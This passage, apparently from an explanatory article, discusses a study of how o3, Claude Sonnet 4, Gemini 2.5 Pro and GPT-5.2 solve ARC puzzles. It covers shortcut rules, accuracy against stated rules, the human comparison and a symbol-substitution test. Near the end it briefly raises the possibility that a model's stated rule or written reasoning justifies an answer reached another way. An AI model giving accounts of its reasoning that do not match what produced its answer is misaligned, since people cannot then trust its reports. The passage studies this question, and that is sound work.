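In the first row, each number appears once and 5 is the second smallest, so Claude's rule returns grey, which is also the middle colour. In the second row, red is the only colour that appears just once. The third row has the same colours as the first in a different order. The middle colour is now red, but the rule still returns grey because it ignores position. Its answer also depends on which number stands for each colour. If orange were 1 instead of 7, the rule would return red for the first row.

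Someone looking at the coloured squares could not have used this rule, because the colours have no numerical order. A defender of the model could reply that Claude's rule fits all the puzzle's evidence and that the designers should have chosen better examples. Beger and colleagues accept that such rules are not mistakes, but they are concerned that the rules do not capture the idea of a middle, so a solver that relies on them would fail on new puzzles that people would consider the same.

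Extra test grids do not always expose an unintended rule. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked because other shapes covered part of the bottom one. The rule would also have worked on the task's other test grids, but it would fail if a shape higher in the stack had larger gaps.

### When a low score hides the right rule

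With pictures, accuracy understated o3's ability instead of overstating it. At its best, o3 completed 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the tasks. It often misread the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, so it could find the rule and still get the answer wrong. Firestone's distinction between performance and competence applies here because poor vision kept the model from showing some of what it could work out.

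The table compares the share of all tasks on which the solver produced a correct grid with the share on which it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. The models could use code. The text figures for intended rules are calculated from Beger and colleagues' percentages for correct and incorrect grids.

| | Text, correct grid | Text, intended rule | Pictures, correct grid | Pictures, intended rule |
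|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | At least 54% |

o3's accuracy was 46 points lower on pictures than on text, but the rate at which it stated the designers' intended rule was only 17 points lower. On text tasks, Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3 did, but its accuracy was 20 points lower. Claude had more trouble than o3 turning a good rule into a correct grid, and o3 produced more correct grids from unintended rules.

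o3 and people also tend to fail on different tasks. With text and code, o3's overall accuracy was within three points of people's, but it scored 80% on counting tasks, where people scored 61%, and 47% on cleaning up noisy grids, where people scored 89%. The researchers found no significant correlation between people's and models' accuracy across concepts. The size of the required answers may explain this more than the concepts do, because counting tasks often need only a small grid, while clean-up tasks require the solver to reproduce a large one.

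### How secure the comparison with people is

The gap between o3's 27% and people's 7% is less certain than it looks, because for 18.8% of people's correct answers, participants gave no rule or one too unclear to classify. Leaving these answers out raises people's share of unintended or wrong rules from 7% to 9%. If every unclassified rule was unintended or wrong, the share rises to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but people who did not understand why their answer worked may well have been more likely to leave the rule blank.

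The earlier study also did not collect people's rules for the grids they got wrong. Some of those people may have found the intended rule but drawn the answer incorrectly, so the 54% in the table is a minimum.

People and models also saw different versions of the puzzles. People were not given the grids of numbers, and might have used number patterns too if they had been. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this but say it does not affect their main point. Others had taken high scores on the text version as evidence that models reason with humanlike concepts, and the models' rules are evidence against that inference regardless of what rules people would have used. The difference in format is a more serious problem for the claim that people are better at finding the intended concept.

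The input format also weakens comparisons of the words people and models used in their rules. People more often used words for objects, such as "shape" and "square", while models more often wrote about cells, rows and values. That may partly reflect how models process the puzzles, but receiving the puzzles as rows of numbers could also explain why they mention rows and values.

Sorting the rules took judgment, and when four researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on about 85% on average. The models' rules also varied between attempts. In a repeat with 48 test grids, each model's rule fell into the same category on all three attempts only slightly more than half the time. The overall proportions stayed stable, so the study is better evidence of how often each model uses unintended rules than of how a model solves a particular puzzle.

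o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also old models by now. Newer ones score far higher on ARC, and they may rely on unintended rules less often, or they may simply be better at finding rules that work.

### Checking a stated rule with an altered puzzle

A stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer. People can be wrong about why they chose something, and Shah and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer it had already reached. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases they examined, including cases where the grid was incorrect. This makes it less likely that the rules were invented afterwards and unrelated to the answers, but a model could still use one rule to find the answer and describe another that fits.

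An altered puzzle can test whether Claude really used its rule about the second-smallest number. If it did, it should wrongly answer "grey" when the row is grey, red, orange. If it answers "red", it probably understood the idea of a middle better than its rule suggested. Researchers would have to repeat the test, since a model can state different rules on different attempts.

Beger and colleagues ran a broader test on a later model, GPT-5.2. They took the public evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and replaced each number with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0. The puzzles stayed the same, but any rule that depended on the order or size of the numbers would no longer work. The table gives the average of two runs.

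| | Numbers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 79.0% | 65.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23.0% | 15.1% |

The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 had adapted too closely to the usual number code, probably because it had trained on ARC tasks. The drop fits that explanation, and GPT-5.2 may also have been using number patterns like the one in Claude's rule. But the symbols may simply have been harder for the model to read as separate cells. Renumbering the colours would be a cleaner test, because the grids would still use familiar digits but any rule based on their order would give different answers. Giving people the same number grids would show whether they use number patterns too.
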